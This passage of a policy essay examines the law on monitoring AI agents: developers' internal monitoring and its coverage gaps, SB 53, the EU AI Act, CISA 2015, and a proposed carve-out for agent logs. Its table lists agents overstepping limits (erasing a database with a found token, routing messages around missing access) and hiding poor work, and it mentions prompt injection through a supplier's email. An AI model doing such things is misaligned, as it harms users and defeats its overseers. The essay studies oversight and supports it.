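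Anthropic might still have legal concerns that it does not publish. It redacts parts of its reports, and a company has little reason to publicize doubts about whether its monitoring is lawful. But the apparent absence of legal obstacles is also consistent with the fact that the United States regulates workplace monitoring lightly.

The law could matter more as monitoring grows. Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, including people. A developer that applied such a system to staff in Germany would need its works council's agreement, and would have trouble arguing that it was monitoring employees only incidentally.

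### OpenAI's coverage and reasons

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring its internal agents. Probes first read signals inside the model, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these find.

The best figures on the coverage of OpenAI's agent monitoring come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had access to the system. For models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, METR estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents using OpenAI's programming interface internally was eligible for monitoring, though this estimate was very uncertain (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*). For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. Eligible traffic is traffic the system could have checked, so the share it did check may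 have been lower.

According to METR, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the evaluation began. By late October, OpenAI said it was monitoring all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers have found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports those found at OpenAI.

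In an interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. It had paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. Computing power used to check an agent's work cannot also train the next model, so a company in a close race has a strong commercial reason to monitor less, even if its lawyers approve the monitoring.

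OpenAI's expansion also came without any obvious change in the law. At both companies, the internal gaps seem to have come mainly from engineering, cost and priorities.

That conclusion may not apply to other developers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports no known case of another company publishing information about reviewing its internal agents' actions after the fact. It recommends that companies report what fraction of their models' output they monitor in each kind of use, and how long they take to detect an attack. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how much a developer monitors.

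The conclusion also does not extend to customers' use, where duties of secrecy and promises to clients helped create the demand for zero data retention. Anthropic suspended its 30-day rule for some of its largest customers. A hospital or bank has more outsiders' data in its logs than a developer testing its own model, and usually has fewer engineers who could design systems to avoid the problem. ICLE's argument is more plausible for these companies, although direct evidence about them is just as scarce.

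### Laws on internal use

Few laws require developers to monitor the agents they use internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. Developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from a model getting around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

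SB 53 does not require developers to monitor a minimum share of runs or to keep logs for a set period. A developer could comply with the law under a framework that promised only light monitoring, as long as it described its practice honestly and kept its promises. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027.

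The EU's AI Act is less clear. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but only when a company places a model on the EU market. According to recital 97, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are unaffected.

An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a developer's commercial products might fail the first condition, because its work is arguably essential to the products. A model that only runs experiments might meet both. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, which covers only high-risk systems, would not settle the matter.

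The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary guidance, such as the October advice from NIST and the two security agencies. A developer not covered by the state laws could therefore run its most capable agents internally with no monitoring and probably not break any US law written specifically for AI.

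## Carve-outs: exceptions that have been tried and exceptions proposed for AI

If an older law obstructs the monitoring of AI agents, a legislature can pass a carve-out, an exception that allows a defined activity and leaves the rest of the law unchanged. Legislatures have already done this for other kinds of monitoring by allowing anyone to act for a stated purpose, allowing only approved people to act, allowing access to one type of data, or suspending a rule until a fixed date.

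### Monitoring for cybersecurity in the United States

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 creates an exception based on the purpose of the monitoring. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a private company may monitor its own information systems "for cybersecurity purposes", regardless of other laws. It may also monitor another company's systems with that company's written consent. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) define monitoring to include acquiring, scanning and possessing information, so the same permission covers collecting, keeping and reading a log.

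This permission overrides the federal Wiretap Act, and another section of the U.S. Code overrides state laws that restrict what the 2015 Act authorises. If the Frankfurt bank's developer scanned the Californian supplier's email on its own servers for hidden instructions, the supplier probably could not sue under California's all-party consent rule. A recorder on the engineer's laptop would need the bank's written consent, but not the supplier's. The bank would still have to comply with the GDPR, which an American statute cannot override.

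The Act also lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control. The developer could therefore send other developers the line of text that hijacked its agent, but not the whole log.

The safeguards are fairly light. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use a tool that does so. It must also protect the indicators it holds from unauthorised access. The section sets no limit on how long a company may keep what it has monitored, and does not require it to tell the people concerned. But the Act does not authorise a company to use the results for anything else, so a developer that scanned logs for hackers would need another legal basis to use the results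 to study its model's behaviour.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, reported that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. After another short gap, Congress renewed it on 3 February until the end of September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes this renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that the next spending bill moved the expiry date to 11 December. A House bill from December would extend the Act again, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*.

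Almost nobody in this dispute objects to the monitoring. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to chair the committee.

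The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This only modestly supports ICLE's theory that legal doubt delays investment, because companies that had already built their systems carried on. A company deciding in October 2025 whether to switch on a new monitor could not have known that Congress would later cover those months retroactively.

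### Whether a misbehaving agent is a "cybersecurity threat"

Even a permanent Act would cover only some of what an agent's overseers look for. The Act counts an action as a cybersecurity threat if it involves a computer system and could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. The threat does not have to come from a human, but the definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that merely break consumer terms of service.

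No court appears to have applied this definition to an agent that acted on its own. The table gives the likely results. The calendar, deleted emails and salaries examples come from Anthropic's comment to NIST.

| What happens | A cybersecurity threat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys hidden instructions in a hacked supplier's email | Yes | An outsider is attacking the bank |
| The agent tries to log in to a system that nobody opened to it | Probably | The attempt is unauthorised |
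| The agent finds a token in unrelated files and erases a database with it | Probably | The token worked, but nobody had given it to the agent for this |
| The agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message in a calendar invitation | Doubtful | It was allowed to edit the calendar |
| A user asks the agent to delete emails that are both recent and from one person, and it deletes every email that is either | Probably not | The user gave it the power to delete emails |
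| The agent works out salaries from documents it may read | Probably not | Every document was open to it |
| The agent does poor work and hides it | No | The security of the system is unaffected |
| A user asks the agent to help design a pathogen | No | The danger is to people, not to a computer |

The doubtful cases depend on whether an AI agent acted without authority, an issue that Anthropic identified in federal guidance. The standard federal definition of a security incident covers events that endanger a system or its information "without lawful authority". An agent that uses the access its user granted arguably has that authority, even if it does something the user would never have approved. Anthropic found that NIST's publications also assume throughout that incidents involve someone acting without authority. NIST's guide to incident response gives seven examples of incidents, and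 each begins with "an attacker". An early draft of its guidance on generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version left them out.

The October 2026 guidance from NIST and the two security agencies partly fills this gap, because its definition of a "control incident" depends on whether anybody instructed the agent to act as it did. But the guidance is voluntary and does not change the statute.

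A developer could also argue, under the Act as it stands, that it scans every run for a "security vulnerability". Protecting a system from such a vulnerability is a cybersecurity purpose, and the term covers any attribute of software that could help to defeat a security control. A model's habit of finding ways around access limits fits that definition quite well. But the Act defines a security control as protection against an "unauthorized effort", so the argument again depends on what the agent had authority to do. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wants Congress to add newer dangers such as distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

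### Approved testers in the United Kingdom

In the UK it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, and the law has no general exception for testing whether an AI model will produce one. A developer could therefore commit this offence by testing its own image generator thoroughly. In November 2025 the government added an exception to its Crime and Policing Bill, which has since become law. Ministers can authorise particular organisations, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to test whether models will produce child sexual abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent.

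The exception depends on regulations that set out who may test and how they must handle what the model produces. Testers cannot rely on it until those regulations are in force. It is too early to judge the exception's results.

The United States appears to have no federal equivalent. Federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That protects a person who comes across an image by accident, but a proper test might take hundreds of attempts and produce far more than two images.

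Approval suits work that a few specialists do. A regulator could approve a dozen evaluators to read European agent logs, much as universities might vet researchers under the proposed safe harbours. Approval would be a poor way to permit routine monitoring, because every company that uses an agent would need a licence to supervise it. The British exception also covers newly generated images, which usually don't show an identifiable person, whereas agent logs contain many details about real people's lives.

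### Sensitive data for correcting bias

An employer cannot check whether its recruitment software rejects too many disabled applicants without knowing which applicants are disabled. The GDPR generally prohibits using such data, so the AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems process it to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

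The July 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The European Commission had also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". In a joint opinion in January, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, argued for keeping the stricter standard, and the final text kept it.

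A company that wants to use sensitive data in a test has more to prove if the law requires strict necessity rather than necessity. It has to show that the test would fail without the data, whereas under the looser standard it can argue that the data makes the test better.

Agent logs would easily meet some of these conditions. For example, synthetic data could not replace them, because it would not show what the bank's agent did. Other conditions would obstruct monitoring. The ban on giving the data to others would stop the bank from sending a log to the developer or an evaluator, and a duty to delete the data when the work is done does not suit monitoring, which is ongoing. Someone testing for bias also needs to know who is disabled, while the bank would prefer its log not to mention a customer's illness at all. A carve-out for logs would therefore have to permit sensitive data that turns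 up by chance and forbid anyone to search for it.

### The EU's temporary permission to scan messages

For years, webmail and messaging companies in Europe voluntarily scanned for child sexual abuse material under the GDPR alone. On 21 December 2020, a change in the EU's definition of a communications service also brought them under the ePrivacy Directive, whose confidentiality rule has no balancing test. Legislators had not intended this update to telecommunications law to stop the scanning.

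Facebook switched off its scanning in the EU that day. Google, Microsoft and several others continued despite the legal risk. Over the next 18 weeks, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children counted 58% fewer EU-related reports. This is the clearest measurement of an older privacy rule reducing monitoring as a side effect. The figure is for reports, not children or offenders, and one widely shared image can produce many reports, so the loss to investigators may have been smaller or larger than 58%.

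The EU passed a temporary exemption from the directive, called a derogation. It took effect in August 2021 and was meant to last three years while legislators negotiated permanent rules. They extended it once, to 3 April 2026, and still had no permanent rules as that date approached.

In March, the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 to support extending the derogation again, to August 2027. But it wanted to exclude encrypted messages and the scanning of traffic data, and talks with the member states failed. Parliament then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, and the derogation expired. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports both votes. The law firm Freshfields (2026) wrote that companies were left without legal cover for what had been standard practice for years.

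The gap lasted almost four months. On 23 July the member states accepted Parliament's amendments, and the Law Society Gazette's *EU fills legal gap on child-abuse material* (2026) reports that the revived derogation runs until 3 April 2028. The Commission called it a bridge to a permanent law. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the 2026 gap comparable to the 58%.

The conditions are much stricter than those of the American Act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026) contains the text that Parliament adopted. A company that relies on the derogation must:

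- assess the effect on privacy and consult its regulator before it uses a scanning technology;
- use the least intrusive technology available, which may detect suspicious patterns in text but may not work out what the text means;
- have a person confirm any new suspected material before reporting it;
- delete data at once if it finds nothing suspicious, and within 12 months of detection if it does;
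- tell users about the scanning, let them complain, and publish its error rates every year.

The derogation does not cover audio, or messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". It lifts only the ePrivacy rule, so a company still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

Some of these conditions would not work for the monitoring of AI agents. A monitor has to understand an agent's reasoning to tell a harmless plan from a harmful one, which it could not do if it were banned from working out the meaning of text. Immediately deleting everything that looks innocent would also have erased the first requests in the 48-day invoice fraud. The human check, the complaints procedure and the published error rates could be kept without much difficulty.

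### ICLE's definition of security-necessary telemetry

ICLE wants NIST to start by publishing a list of the kinds of records an agent produces, sorted by how much they reveal about people, and identifying which are necessary for security. The list would separate tool-call metadata, logins and error signals from data that profiles someone's behaviour. NIST would also provide sample tables of who may see each kind of record and for how long, and designs that keep security data separate from other uses. Further guidance would cover health care, finance, education and workplaces, where several laws apply to the same log.

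NIST cannot exempt anyone from a statute. Under ICLE's proposal, other authorities would adopt the definition in their own safe harbours, including the Federal Trade Commission, the US health department and the EDPB. The Federal Trade Commission could plausibly treat a company that followed NIST's tables as having acted reasonably. The EDPB is much less likely to defer to an American agency, and a plaintiff suing under California's wiretap law would not have to defer.

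ICLE would also judge monitoring by what a company does with the data, rather than by whether it acquired a message in transit or in storage. If the supplier wrote to the bank about a file format, the bank could check the message for hidden instructions but could not mine it for sales leads. ICLE would keep the restrictions on general interception, which it regards as real protection against mass surveillance.

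I think the definition is worth adding because it would take little effort and remove an excuse. But it would mostly help with metadata, which companies can already justify fairly easily. The same statutes would still apply to the text of the email and the model's reasoning.

### The EU's pending amendments

The Commission's proposals of November 2025 would go further, because they would change the law itself. Parliament and the member states have passed the part that amends the AI Act but not the part that amends the GDPR and the rule on users' devices. As the Commission proposed them, four changes would affect agent logs:

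- A company could store or read data on a person's device without consent if this were necessary for the security of a service that the person had requested, or of the device used for it.
- A company that develops or operates an AI system could hold leftover sensitive data, provided it had tried to avoid collecting the data and removed what it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep the data out of the system's output.
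- The GDPR would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest.
- Information would count as personal data only for those who could realistically identify the person.

The device exception would help a safety recorder used to detect a hijacked session on the engineer's laptop, but the legality of one used to study the model's faults for the benefit of other banks would still be doubtful. The proposal would also keep the old rule for non-personal data and for subscribers that are companies. Because the bank is the subscriber and the engineer is the user, lawyers could disagree about which rule applies to the recorder.

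The change on sensitive data would address the most serious legal weakness of full logs, if monitoring an agent counts as operating it. But having to remove sensitive data once it is found would leave gaps in the log, perhaps where an investigator needed to see what the agent had read. The privacy regulators have opposed the narrower definition of personal data, which they think would weaken protection generally. Recognizing legitimate interest would add little, since the EDPB already accepts that security can be a legitimate interest.

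### What a narrow carve-out could contain

None of these models would do by itself. A carve-out for agent logs could borrow the purpose from the American Act, most of the safeguards from the European derogation, and the treatment of sensitive data from the AI Act. In plain words, it might provide that:

1. A company that develops or uses an AI agent may record the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and account. It may not use this permission to record people's keystrokes or screens, or files the agent did not open.
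2. It may examine the record to find out whether the agent exceeded its instructions, whether somebody hijacked it, or whether a user is trying to cause serious harm. It does not matter whether the agent had technical permission for what it did.
3. A program reads first. A person may open a run only after an alert or for a documented investigation, or as part of a small random sample that checks the program's accuracy. A separate log records each time somebody does so.
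4. The company may keep full text for 90 days and an outline for a year. It may keep a suspicious run until the investigation ends.
5. Nobody may use the record to assess employees, sell advertising or search for sensitive facts about a person. The company may use flagged runs to improve the monitor, after removing names, but not to train other products.
6. An approved evaluator may read the record under the same limits. The police need a warrant, except when someone's life is in danger.
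7. The company must tell employees and customers about the monitoring, include a notice in messages its agents send, and publish how many runs it flagged and how often it was wrong. People may complain to a regulator and sue over misuse.
8. The legislature reviews the exception after five years. If it does not renew the exception, companies have a year to wind down.

The second clause closes the gap that Anthropic described. The 90 days in the fourth clause come from the invoice fraud, where the building company noticed the missing money on day 90. Other cases would support other figures. A year's notice would avoid a repeat of April 2026, when scanning lost its legal basis overnight because two institutions had failed to agree.

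No single legislature could enact all of this. Congress could lift the federal and state wiretap rules for such monitoring, and the EU could lift its rules on devices, messages and sensitive data found by chance. I would leave works councils' rights alone, because companies can manage the negotiations, and these give employees a way to enforce the fifth clause. Monitoring under the carve-out should also stay voluntary, because the Fourth Amendment would probably apply if the US government ordered companies to monitor their users.

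Customers that hold their own logs would need the exception less, because fewer outsiders see their data. But a customer's automated monitor still reads the supplier's email, so the exception should cover that monitoring too.

### Civil-liberties objections

Critics of surveillance have seen narrow exceptions widen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups opposed the 2015 Act as a surveillance law. The Act does let the government use shared indicators to pursue some other crimes, including identity theft and espionage. A company with 90 days of everyone's agent logs would attract requests from police forces, divorce lawyers and its own marketing department. A ban on reuse helps only if somebody enforces it, so the draft lets people sue. Even then, a later legislature could repeal the ban and keep the logs. Storing less is the most dependable protection, and a legislature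 worried about a later repeal could reasonably choose 30 days instead of 90.

A related complaint is that temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. The EU planned its derogation to last three years, but by 2028 it will have been in force for most of seven. When the Commission evaluated it in 2023, the data from companies and governments was too patchy to establish whether the scanning was proportionate, but legislators still renewed the derogation. The draft could address this by making renewal depend on published figures, so a company that did not report its error rates would lose the exception.

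The most serious objection of principle is in the European text itself. According to one of its recitals, permanent, general and indiscriminate analysis of everyone's communications interferes with the right to confidentiality. Supporters of agent monitoring can reply that a log covers only what an agent handled, and that a person who gives an agent her inbox has already let a machine read it. That reply works for the Frankfurt bank's case, where the agent wrote one email. It gets weaker as people hand more of their correspondence to agents, because a log of everything the agents read would then be close to a record of everything those people wrote and received. The supplier's staff never chose an agent, and a notice at the bottom of an email gives them little choice if they want to keep the bank's business.

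Opponents can also argue that nobody has shown that exceptions are needed. Anthropic and OpenAI closed large gaps in their internal monitoring without a change in the law, and ICLE did not name a company that had stopped keeping logs for legal reasons. I think this objection succeeds for American developers' internal agents. It is less convincing for a developer that scans a live phone call with someone in California, or a European bank whose full logs contain health data, because the text of the statutes conflicts with monitoring in those cases. A legislature could start with exceptions for those two cases and require evidence of need before adding others.
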